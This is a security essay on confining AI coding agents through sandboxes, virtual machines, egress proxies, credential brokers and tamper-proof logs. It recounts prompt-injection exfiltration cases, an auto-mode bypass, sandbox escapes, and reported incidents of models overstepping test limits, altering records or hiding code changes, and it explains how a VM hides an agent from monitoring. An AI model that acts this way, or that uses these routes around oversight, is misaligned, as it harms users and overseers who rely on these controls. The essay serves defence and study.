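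In August 2026, Willison described a project whose setup instructions tell the agent to fetch a package that turns out to be malicious, and doubted that any version of Claude Code's auto mode could catch this. A strict label rule would catch it, because the instruction came from outside and running a new package is a consequential action. But the same rule would stop the agent from setting up a legitimate project, because the kind of source and the kind of action are the same and only the contents of the package differ.

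The best reply is that a policy can limit an agent's results without predicting its steps. OpenAI describes a coding agent that may inspect a private repository, run approved tests and open a draft pull request. The repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. The repository's rules block both changes, and the agent is not authorized to merge its own work. It may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the harm does not reach production. This approach suits coding well because the list of approved packages and the rules for merging change much less often than the steps of the work. It would also block Willison's malicious package, unless someone had approved it.

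Another reply is to distinguish more levels of trust. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that express degrees of influence, and more permissive rules for signed documentation or changes from an authenticated maintainer. This would help with well-known libraries. But a signature only identifies the author, and an attacker who steals a maintainer's key can sign anything.

Microsoft's tools can ask a person for approval whenever a rule would block an action. This keeps the agent useful and produces fewer requests than asking about every command. It works for an agent that rarely reads outside text. But a coding agent may open a public web page in its first minute, and every consequential action after that would need approval, which would bring back approval fatigue.

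Users also have to write the security policies and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL paper lists among the system's main limitations, according to Willison. PACE removes much of that work by deriving the policy from the request, but a request such as "get the tests passing" gives little indication of what the agent may change.

In auto mode, a model judges each action instead of relying on a policy written in advance, so it copes better with vague requests. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August 2026 but left it optional for enterprise customers. Within two weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that he said got past auto mode 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). According to OpenAI's guide, a reviewing model can advise, but it should never be the only protection against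 something that must not happen automatically.

Strict labels are practical today for a narrow job such as sorting bug reports. They are harder to apply to the coding agent on the example laptop because it has a shell. The gateway can check a command but not everything the command reads, so it has to give the output the most restrictive label of any file the command could have opened. On this laptop, those files include the developer's private files and everything downloaded from strangers. If the agent could open only the project folder, it could do most of its work under the same rule.

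## What can confinement guarantee when the other checks fail?

Confinement can guarantee that certain files, credentials and servers stay out of an agent's reach, whatever instructions the agent follows. It can't guarantee that the agent won't misuse what it can still reach. Permission prompts and classifiers rely on a person or a model to judge each action, and those judgments are sometimes wrong. Confinement instead limits what the agent can do. If the agent's environment doesn't contain the developer's cloud credentials, the agent can't send them anywhere, even if it follows a prompt injection or an employee pastes in an attacker's prompt.

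According to Anthropic, Claude Code decides whether to allow a command before it runs, based largely on the command's text. A command that looks harmless but starts a harmful program may therefore pass. The operating system enforces a sandbox while the command runs, so the limits apply to whatever the command does and to every program it starts.

### From file rules to separate machines

The lightest form of confinement is a rule about which files the agent may open. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow such rules, and Cowork can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. These rules depend on careful programming. Anthropic warns that software must follow a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) before checking whether the agent may use the path, because a link inside a permitted folder can lead outside it. Rules for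 the agent's file tools also don't necessarily apply to its shell, so an agent that may not open a file with its reading tool might still print the contents with a command.

A process sandbox closes that gap by having the operating system restrict a program and everything it starts. macOS has a built-in framework for this called Seatbelt, and agents on Linux commonly use bubblewrap. The program still runs under the developer's account but can't open everything the account can.

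A container gives the agent its own file system, which holds only the files developers choose to include. A forgotten credentials file therefore stays outside, whereas a process sandbox often requires developers to list the files to hide. But the container may still hold the agent's own login. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if a container is the only boundary, a malicious project can steal anything inside it, including the credentials for Codex.

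Containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw could let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program would normally need a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to get out. It is therefore safer to give an agent more freedom inside a virtual machine than inside a container. Docker Sandboxes, for example, runs an agent in a small virtual machine where it can install packages and act as administrator. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, the agent still can't open files on the host outside the folders the user has shared.

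Running the agent on a remote development machine keeps it away from the laptop's browser and localhost servers. In Codex's cloud version, the machine has network access during setup, along with any secrets it needs to install the project's software. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline unless the user has allowed internet access. A remote machine could still be as dangerous as the laptop if it were inside the company network and held the developer's usual credentials.

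### Egress proxies and credential brokers

Most useful agents need some network access, if only to download packages. An egress proxy restricts where they can connect. In Claude Code's sandbox, shell commands can reach the network only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the destination's name against a list of permitted domains. By default it doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't check what a command is sending. It also relies on the name the command supplies, and Anthropic warns that a program could use this to disguise its real destination.

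Companies differ on what to block. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's policy for its own staff, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. *Network isolation*, the documentation for an agent sandbox from the Czech internet company Seznam, describes nearly the opposite policy. The sandbox blocks private addresses, including ranges that mesh networks commonly use, and leaves the public internet open so that package downloads and public MCP servers work without configuration. This protects internal databases from the agent, but a hijacked agent can send the project's source code anywhere on the public internet.

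A credential broker lets the agent use a credential without seeing it. Claude Code's version, called masking, works as follows for a token in an environment variable:

1. The real token stays outside the sandbox, and commands inside see a placeholder.
2. A command sends a request that contains the placeholder.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and checks that its destination may receive the token.
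4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.

A thief who copies the placeholder can't use it elsewhere. But a hijacked agent can still send requests through the broker, and could delete a production database if the broker holds a powerful cloud credential. A broker therefore works best with a narrow credential, such as the 15-minute task token for one branch. If the user doesn't specify which hosts may receive a masked token, Claude Code sends the real one to any permitted host when a request to that host contains the placeholder. OpenAI notes that a broker can stop issuing new tokens after an incident, but someone still has to deal with the tokens it has already issued.

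### What the published designs leave within reach

#### Claude Code

After Anthropic added the operating-system sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84% because commands inside the sandbox no longer needed individual approval. Fewer prompts help security by reducing approval fatigue, though the 84% figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox prevented.

The sandbox is off by default and doesn't run on native Windows. It covers only shell commands, so MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access. A sandboxed command can write only to the project and a few other folders, but it can read almost the whole computer, including credential files, unless the user blocks access to them.

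Wide read access can expose secrets even if commands can't contact unapproved sites. Anything a command prints becomes part of the agent's conversation, which goes to the model provider. A hijacked agent could then pass a secret from the conversation to an MCP server or the web-fetching tool, neither of which is inside the sandbox.

Commands can't contact servers on the laptop's localhost by default, but they can reach an internal server if someone approves its name. Since version 2.1.284, the proxy has refused to connect to most permitted names that resolve only to the laptop itself or to a cloud metadata address, but it still connects to ordinary private addresses.

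#### Codex and Cursor

By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox that lets them write only in the workspace and temporary folders and blocks their network access. If users allow network access without also turning on Codex's proxy, commands can connect anywhere. With the proxy on, Codex blocks localhost and private addresses, even when a permitted hostname resolves to one. OpenAI acknowledges that this check reduces the risk of DNS rebinding but doesn't eliminate it.

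Like Claude Code's sandbox, OpenAI's doesn't cover everything. OpenAI's *Permissions* says that MCP servers, browser tools and commands the user has approved to run outside the sandbox have separate controls. The page also has an example configuration that stops commands from reading files outside the workspace, which suggests that the standard workspace setting allows them to.

Cursor's default settings are similar. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* states that the sandbox denies network access unless a rule allows it, and blocks loopback, private and metadata addresses. But commands can read the whole system, including the folder that usually holds the developer's keys for logging in to other machines. A newer setting limits reading to the workspace, with a few exceptions.

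#### Cowork

Anthropic gave Cowork a stronger boundary because many of its users can't judge whether a shell command is safe. The first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, including the agent loop, which is the part of the harness that sends prompts to the model and carries out its tool calls. Nothing on the user's computer was visible there except the folder the user chose and Claude's settings folder. Nothing outside the virtual machine could grant the agent an exception.

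Anthropic later moved Cowork's agent loop onto the host because, when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable and the agent couldn't help the user fix the problem. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there, they broke when it was updated, and some needed to communicate with programs on the host, such as databases.

Anthropic says that moving the agent loop had little effect on security because the virtual machine still confines the code that Claude runs. This is a good argument about code, but the virtual machine no longer confines the agent's other tools. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, file reads and writes, web fetches and local MCP servers run on the user's device, where the application's permission system controls access. A bug in that system could expose files that the original design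 had hidden.

Cowork now runs in the cloud by default, with local sessions still available for existing desktop deployments. A cloud session can't contact private addresses directly, but it can reach the user's laptop through the desktop app if the app is open. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, this connection gives the session access to local folders, local MCP servers, the browser and the screen. A hijacked session might therefore reach an internal website through the user's browser, although Cowork checks each local tool call against the user's permissions.

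| Design | Files it can read | Localhost on the laptop | Internal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's shell sandbox | Almost all, by default | Not by default | Yes, if someone approves the server's name |
| Codex, default settings | Probably most of the computer | No | No |
| Codex, network on without its proxy | Probably most of the computer | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor, default settings | Almost all | No | No |
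| Cowork, local session | Shared folders | Through local MCP servers | Through local MCP servers; code in the virtual machine follows the network policy |
| Cowork, cloud session | Shared folders, while the desktop app is open | Only through the app | Only through the app |

In each case, tools that run outside the boundary may have wider access than the table shows.

Boundaries like these can also fail. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes attacks that worked because programs outside a sandbox trusted files that the agent had written inside it. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers found a way out of Cowork's isolation on Macs and that Anthropic had partly mitigated the problem. Anthropic has also seen Claude models break out of a sandbox with no attacker involved, because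 it was in the way of finishing a task.

### How data left Cowork through an approved domain

In January 2026, researchers showed that files could leave Cowork even though its virtual machine and egress proxy worked as designed. The proxy let the virtual machine contact only a short list of domains, which included Anthropic's API because Cowork can't function without it.

The researchers, from the security company PromptArmor, placed a file with hidden instructions in the user's shared folder. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

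Willison (2026) covered the disclosure on 14 January in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. The disclosure came two days after Cowork's release as a research preview, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. PromptArmor says that Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying weakness in Claude's chat product, and that Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it.

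Cowork's designers had treated the allowlist as a set of domains that Claude could safely connect to. Anthropic concluded that adding a domain to the list grants the agent every function it can reach there. One domain can serve many customers and offer many functions. For example, a code host uses the same domain name for a company's private repository and a stranger's public one, and lets people publish as well as download. A proxy that checks only the name permits all of these uses.

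Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy rejects any request that doesn't use the token created for that Cowork session, so the fix checks whose account a request uses as well as where it is going. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data on the agent's behalf. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

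This repair protects only one destination. A similar check for a code host would need a proxy that can read encrypted requests and recognise the right account. Limiting what the agent posts from that account would still require rules about individual actions, like the gateway policy for issue 214.

Anthropic found that widely used parts such as the hypervisor held up in its incidents, and that the part that failed was the egress proxy it had built itself. A company that writes its own proxy or broker should test it at least as thoroughly as the sandbox around the agent.

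### The example laptop before and after

Suppose the developer moves the coding agent on the example laptop into a virtual machine that has a fresh copy of one project and no mesh client. Outside the virtual machine, an egress proxy allows connections to the model provider, the code host, the issue-tracker gateway and the company's store of approved packages. A broker holds the agent's model-provider login and the task token for the code host. For those two services, the proxy accepts only requests that use the broker's credentials.

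The middle column of the table shows what happens if the developer instead runs Claude Code on the laptop with its shell sandbox turned on and the other settings unchanged.

| Within the agent's reach | No confinement | Shell sandbox | Virtual machine, proxy and broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credentials | Can read and use them | Can read them; commands can use them only if someone approves the cloud provider's address | None |
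| Browser logins | Can use them through the browser | May be able to read the browser's stored files | None |
| Code host | All 40 repositories, with the personal token | The same token, if someone approves the host | One branch and a pull request, for 15 minutes |
| Files | Everything the developer can open | Reads almost everything; writes mainly to the project | Its own copy of one project |
| Agent gateway on localhost | Can connect | Commands can't connect | None |
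| Issue tracker | Everything the MCP server allows | The same, because the MCP connection is outside the sandbox | The actions allowed for issue 214 |
| Servers on the mesh | Any that the mesh's rules permit | Only those that someone approves | None |
| Public internet | Anywhere | Sites that someone approves; the web-fetching tool has its own rules | The model provider and the code host |

The agent can no longer destroy a production database, because it has neither the credentials nor a route to the database. The setup in the middle column is also an improvement, but it depends partly on what the developer later approves and leaves more secrets where the agent can read them.

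A hijacked agent in the virtual machine could still ruin its copy of the project, push harmful code to its branch or post confidential code where other employees can read it.

The agent's work must eventually leave the virtual machine, and the developer may then run it on the laptop with full access. OpenAI warns about this risk from scripts, build steps and other files that another program might run later. Some tools protect the most dangerous of these files. Zed, a code editor, never lets its agent write to a project's Git folder, where the agent could otherwise plant a command that runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox protects Git hooks and its own settings files. Docker Sandboxes, by contrast, lets the agent change everything in a shared folder, including Git hooks.

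Giving the agent a separate copy of the project avoids some of this, because the developer's own Git folder and settings stay unchanged. But as with a separate user account, the developer should still run the project's tests inside the boundary until someone has reviewed the agent's changes.

### Setup, broken tools and exceptions

Stronger separation generally takes more work. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates the setup effort for Claude Code's shell sandbox as minimal on a Mac and low on Linux. It rates a preconfigured development container as medium and a virtual machine as high. An Anthropic cloud session needs almost no setup, but the project then runs on Anthropic's servers.

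Confinement also breaks ordinary development tools. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's shell sandbox, and neither do most database clients, because they don't use the proxy. On a Mac, Git can't connect to a code host over SSH, a common way to log in. On Linux, a test can't reach a database on the laptop's localhost, because each sandboxed command has its own localhost.

After each failure, the developer is tempted to add an exception, often one much broader than needed. On a Mac, one Claude Code setting lets a command reach a test database on localhost, but it also opens every other localhost port. On the example laptop, that would give the agent a way back to the gateway. *Claude Code Sandbox*, an internal guide from the software company makandra, recommends opening every Unix domain socket on the system so that the agent can run tests against a database. The guide acknowledges the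 exposure but considers the risk acceptable. Those sockets may include one that controls Docker on the host, and Anthropic warns that access to such a socket effectively gives the agent access to the host.

Developers can also exclude commands from Claude Code's sandbox. Those commands run with the developer's full access. If an excluded command takes its instructions from a file in the project, the agent can change the file and then run the command. Claude may also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, and if an existing rule allows the command, it reruns without a prompt.

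By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start. A company can use centrally managed settings to make Claude Code stop instead, and to prevent it from retrying blocked commands outside the sandbox. But the company has to make routine work possible inside the sandbox. OpenAI warns that if controls get in the way of legitimate work, people may turn to tools with less oversight.

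Running the service an agent needs inside the boundary is usually safer than opening a path to the laptop. Docker Sandboxes gives each virtual machine its own Docker engine, so the agent can start a test database there. The tests then work without access to the laptop's localhost or to Docker on the host, though the second database uses extra memory and disk space.

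## What changes if the agent itself may be the adversary?

If the agent itself may be the adversary, a company can still rely on controls that the agent cannot change, but not on the agent's own judgement or on filters that look for a stranger's instructions. In a prompt injection, someone else's harmful instructions reach the agent as text. But a model can also take harmful actions that nobody asked for, and then there is no hostile text for a filter to find.

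### An attacker's aim or the agent's own

Anthropic divides the risks from agents into user misuse, outside attacks and model misbehaviour, in which the agent takes a harmful action that no one requested. Misbehaviour includes two different cases. An overeager agent pursues the user's goal but treats a security control as an obstacle. In agentic misalignment, as Anthropic defines it, the model acts on its own motivation against the user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human colleague.

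Suppose the coding agent on the example laptop is fixing the bug in issue 214, and this time the bug report is harmless. The tests keep failing because they need a cloud database. An overeager agent might find the developer's cloud credentials and use them to make the tests pass. A misaligned agent might weaken a security check in the project and leave the change out of its summary. In both cases, the agent would have a valid identity and would not have read any text from an attacker.

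There is much more evidence of agents overstepping their limits than of agents having hidden aims. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. The test environment was actually online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Nine days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

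A test by the UK AI Security Institute had a similar outcome. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases were off.

All these tests were cybersecurity exercises, so they are a poor guide to how often a coding agent would do something similar. Anthropic judged the models' actions in its own incidents misaligned but narrow. The models kept to the exercise, never tried to hide evidence and sometimes tried to stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases outside these exercises, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website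 when it should not have, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company found minimal real-world impact.

Newer models overstep their limits less often. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. However, its output raised the possibility that it was being tested more often than the output of other recent Claude models did, which makes its test results a weaker guide to its behaviour at work.

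There is little evidence that agents in real use have hidden aims. Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that its monitoring found no overtly malicious actions, no long-term strategic deception and no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). That is reassuring about crude misbehaviour, but monitoring might miss an agent that was good at deception.

A company can prepare for an adversarial agent without deciding how likely one is, because the strongest defences work whatever makes an agent misbehave. Anthropic points out that keeping credentials out of the sandbox works as well against a misbehaving model as against an attacker.

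### Which defences lose their value?

| Defence | Against a prompt injection | Against an agent with an unwanted aim |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | Catches some attacks | Has nothing to catch |
| Rule based on who wrote the text | Blocks risky actions after the agent reads a stranger's text | Sees only trusted text, so allows them |
| The model's own judgement | Resists most attempts | Is the thing in doubt |
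| The agent's account of its work | Usually honest, unless the injection changes it | May be false |
| Second model that reviews actions | Catches many harmful actions | Still helps, but may share the first model's faults |
| Narrow permissions, confinement and egress controls | Limit the damage | Limit the damage, if the agent can't change them |

Information-flow labels remain partly useful against an adversarial agent. Confidentiality labels still stop it from sending the sales figures to someone outside the list, whatever made it try, but integrity labels don't help when every source is trustworthy and the agent is not.

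A reviewing model is more useful if it doesn't see the agent's explanations, as in Claude Code's auto mode. But if the same developer trained the agent and the reviewer in similar ways, they may miss the same problems.

An agent that resists prompt injection may still act outside its permitted boundaries. For example, it could ignore every instruction injected through a bug report and still take cloud credentials without permission. A company choosing a model therefore needs results on both properties. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports them separately. It states that the model resists injections better than Opus 5 and is much less likely than recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given.

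Confinement is still useful, but mistakes in setting it up matter more because the agent can inspect the laptop directly, while an attacker who writes an injection usually has to guess what is on it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reviewed recent tests of unreleased models and found no model that had broken through the company's sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. Models had exploited several misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. A company should therefore check what its sandbox actually permits, including every exception that developers have added.

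### What must lie beyond the agent's power to change

Suppose a rule in a settings file forbids the agent from contacting the cloud provider, but the agent can edit the file. An agent determined to contact the provider can change the rule first, so the rule restrains only an agent that would have obeyed it anyway. The same applies to whatever protects the rule. If the file belongs to another account but the agent can read that account's password, the agent can still edit the file.

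So a control binds an uncooperative agent only if the agent can't change it, either directly or through something else within its reach. This applies to four things in particular:

- **Policy**, because it decides what the agent may do.
- **Credentials**, because an agent that holds them can go around the component that enforces the policy.
- **Logs**, because people need them to notice a problem and work out what happened. Anthropic has published case studies of agents altering records and hiding code changes.
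- **The agent's own settings**, because they determine which tools it starts with and which checks it runs under.

An agent can gain more access through indirect routes that are easy to miss. Many teams keep their access policies as files in a code repository. If the coding agent can propose changes there, only an attentive reviewer can stop it from rewriting its own rules. An agent can also use another agent's permissions by asking that agent to act for it. Clinton recounts a harmless case in which Anthropic's incident-response agent asked a coding agent for a fix.

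### The six-agency guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) contains most of this requirement, spread over several lists of recommendations. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with five other cyber security agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies address both threats to agents and harm from the agents' own behaviour. They warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, or conceal a vulnerability it has found.

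In one of their scenarios, an agent installs security patches and can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. This agent has no aim of its own, but an adversarial agent with the same permissions could erase the record of its actions.

The table applies the guidance to the example laptop.

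| | Where the coding agent can change it | Where it belongs | Matching provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A rules file in the developer's home folder | A server or system account that the agent can't write to | A central policy decision point checks each request; agents can't override their constraints |
| Credentials | The home folder | A broker outside the agent's virtual machine | Agents get credentials for high-impact actions only when they need them, and can't modify their own privileges |
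| Logs | Session records under the developer's account | A collector that accepts new entries but no edits | Agents have no write access to logs; a human reviews any request to delete them |
| Agent's settings | The project folder | Settings that the company manages | Agents prove that they run the expected, unmodified code |

Two other provisions keep the agent from getting around controls indirectly. System designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval. An agent also needs approval to delegate work unless the grant has an expiry time and a recorded chain of who gave it.

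Some of the recommendations help less against an adversarial agent than they appear to. Proof that an agent runs unmodified code rules out tampering, but the unmodified model may already contain the unwanted aim. The agencies also suggest that redundant agents check each other's outputs and that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. But a fault from training is in every copy of the model, whereas an injection affects only the agents that read it. Three copies could therefore approve the same bad action, so the checking agents should at least use different models.

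The central decision point is hard to use for an agent's local actions on a laptop. A call to the issue tracker can pass through a gateway that consults the decision point, but a command that deletes a local file never leaves the machine. Sending every such command to a server for approval would make the agent slow, and useless offline. A more realistic way to control local actions is to run the agent in a sandbox that enforces limits the company has set in advance.

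### Finding the agents in the first place

The agencies want organisations to keep a trusted registry of agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it. In a data centre, the platform that starts the agents can supply most of this, but a developer can install an agent on a laptop in a minute without telling anyone.

Denying access to unregistered agents doesn't stop an agent that uses the developer's login, so a company also has to look for agents on the machines themselves. It can, for instance, search laptops for known agent programs, their settings files and the ports they listen on. These searches would miss an agent on a personal computer or a rented server, so keeping company credentials off such machines helps more.

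A useful registry entry would record the agent's name, the person responsible for it, the machine it runs on, the model and its version, the MCP servers, the credentials the agent can use and the way to stop it. The model version matters because an update can change an agent's behaviour without changing its permissions. Tools can also change. Anthropic notes that a company can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin its version, but the operator of a remote tool can alter it at any time after approval.

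### Why a virtual machine hides the agent from monitoring

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their laptops. It uses the operating system to monitor which programs start, which files they open and where they connect, and it reports anything suspicious to a security team.

Running an agent in a virtual machine isolates it from the laptop but also hides its activity from the laptop's monitoring software. When the agent starts a program there, the virtual machine's own kernel runs it, so the laptop's operating system can't report it. According to Anthropic, Cowork's virtual machine appears to EDR software as one opaque hypervisor process.

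Anthropic's remedy lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which the company concedes is not the same as live monitoring. An organization could install a monitoring program inside the virtual machine, but an agent with administrator rights there could switch it off. Such an agent might also falsify logs produced by software inside the machine before anyone exports them.

Recording what crosses the boundary is safer. The egress proxy can log every connection, the credential broker every use of a token, and the gateway every tool call. The agent can't edit these records, and they cover every action that could affect the rest of the company, though they don't show what the agent did inside the boundary. The code host and the issue tracker also keep their own logs. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems whose records people can compare with the agent's reports.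 If the agent's summary lists two changed files but the code host received three, someone should inspect the unlisted file.

The loss of visibility is also smaller than it first seems. On a laptop without a virtual machine, EDR software can record each command a coding agent runs, but the commands run under the developer's account and may look like the developer's own.

#### Records that nobody reads

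Problems can go unnoticed even when they are logged. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that agents produce very large logs with a lot of repetition, and that it is hard to extract anything meaningful from them.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

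Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January incident, even though it had unusually good records and a strong reason to read them. It could find the incident only because it had kept the transcripts. A firm that deletes its agents' logs after 30 days would no longer have had them.

Anthropic has since added a faster check for its tests, a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. Anthropic says the classifier blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. When it works, this is much better than a search months later, but like any classifier it will miss some cases, so the logs are still necessary.

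### What slow detection cost METR

In March 2026, an outsider stole an API key from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. The thief was not an agent, but the incident shows what can happen when nobody monitors how a valid credential is used.

A researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server that also held a METR key for publicly available models. The researcher had meant the server to require a Google login. According to METR (2026), a flaw in the application, which an AI had largely written, silently disabled the login instead of refusing access, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, got an agent there to reveal the key, and set up lasting access to the machine.

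Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR itself didn't lose that money. It had three explanations for not noticing:

- Its ordinary evaluations used huge amounts of computing and often produced strange errors, so staff were used to both.
- The internal dashboard didn't show all users the requests that the provider had turned away for exceeding usage limits.
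- Free credits imposed no natural ceiling on spending, and METR had no way at the time to set one for that key.

If the spending was steady, the theft cost about $29,000 a day. An alert that led someone to revoke the key after one day would have prevented about 95% of the loss. A key that expired after 15 minutes would have limited the loss to about $300, unless the thief had lasting access to the machine and could collect each new key.

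METR's other controls limited the harm. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, and METR found no sign that the attacker had accessed anything beyond the one key. But the server belonged to the researcher, so METR's monitoring and inventory were of little use. METR has since tightened its rules on putting credentials on outside machines, begun reviewing applications before researchers publish them, and added spending alerts where the provider allows them.

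An adversarial agent would be harder to spot than a thief with a stolen credential, because it would use its own credential from the expected machine, during expected hours, and probably sparingly. Spending alerts would be unlikely to catch an agent that copied one confidential file.

### How to revoke a local agent's access

When METR traced the theft, it revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped the server and made a copy of it for investigators, replaced every credential on it, and copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. The researcher lost access to everything because an investigation couldn't yet tell what the attacker had reached. For an agent with its own identity, a company could start more narrowly:

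1. Revoke the agent's tokens at the services that issued them, and stop the broker from supplying more.
2. Stop the agent from outside, by shutting down its virtual machine or process. Asking the agent to stop relies on its cooperation.
3. Copy the machine before anyone cleans it.
4. Replace every credential that the agent could have read, whether or not the logs show that it used them.
5. Check what the agent left behind, such as saved notes, settings, scheduled tasks and code on its branches, before a new session starts.

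Revoking the agent's tokens may not take effect immediately. Some services check a token's signature without asking the issuer whether the token is still valid, so a revoked token works until it expires. This is another reason to keep token lifetimes short. If the laptop is offline, revocation protects the company's services, but the agent can keep changing local files until someone reaches the machine.

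All of this is harder if the agent shares the developer's login, because people hesitate to lock out a colleague over one odd log entry.

The agencies also recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Such rules act faster than a person can. A false alarm does little harm if it only pauses one task, but it is more harmful if it cuts off an agent in the middle of a database migration, so the company has to decide beforehand which work an alarm may interrupt.

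### Does this much suspicion make agents useless?

Restricting an agent's access also limits the work it can do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out many of the jobs companies buy them for. In practice, agents are already used for riskier work. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier. The company argues that as agents take on work that once needed a person or a team, organisations also lose more by not using them.

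However, many of the precautions against a hostile agent barely inconvenience the developer. An agent works just as fast when the log is on another machine and a broker holds the token. A tight boundary also reduces the need for approvals, and Anthropic built its standard development container for Claude Code so that the agent could work unattended. The main inconveniences are the access that the agent doesn't get and the approvals that remain.

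The agencies' answer to those costs is graduated autonomy. An organisation starts an agent with limited access, evaluates it continuously, gives it more freedom as people come to understand it, and takes freedom away after failures. For the coding agent, the stages might be:

1. It reads the project and proposes changes, which the developer applies. The worst result is bad advice.
2. It works unattended in a virtual machine and opens pull requests. The worst result is harmful code that waits for a reviewer.
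3. It merges changes to the documentation without review. The worst result is a misleading manual until someone restores the old one.
4. It deploys to a test server that holds no real data. The worst result is a broken server that the team has to rebuild.

A good record justifies less trust than it seems to. If an agent completes 300 comparable tasks without a violation, we can be 95% confident that its true violation rate is below 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 clean tasks. Both figures are valid only if the agent behaves on the next task as it did on the earlier ones. An agent may instead act differently when it has more access or detects a test, and the agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour under evaluation. A new model version also requires new evidence.

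Whether an agent moves up a stage should therefore depend mainly on whether the company could tolerate and undo the worst result, and secondarily on the agent's record. By this standard, the coding agent could reach the fourth stage fairly soon, even if nobody was sure of its motives.

The objection is much stronger for work that needs broad powers at short notice. An agent that responds to outages may have to restart services or change live settings within minutes, and some of those changes can't be undone. A company could let such an agent investigate freely and make reversible changes, while an on-call engineer approves the rest. But during an outage at night, that engineer is likely to be tired and in a hurry, and may have little except the agent's own explanation to base the decision on.
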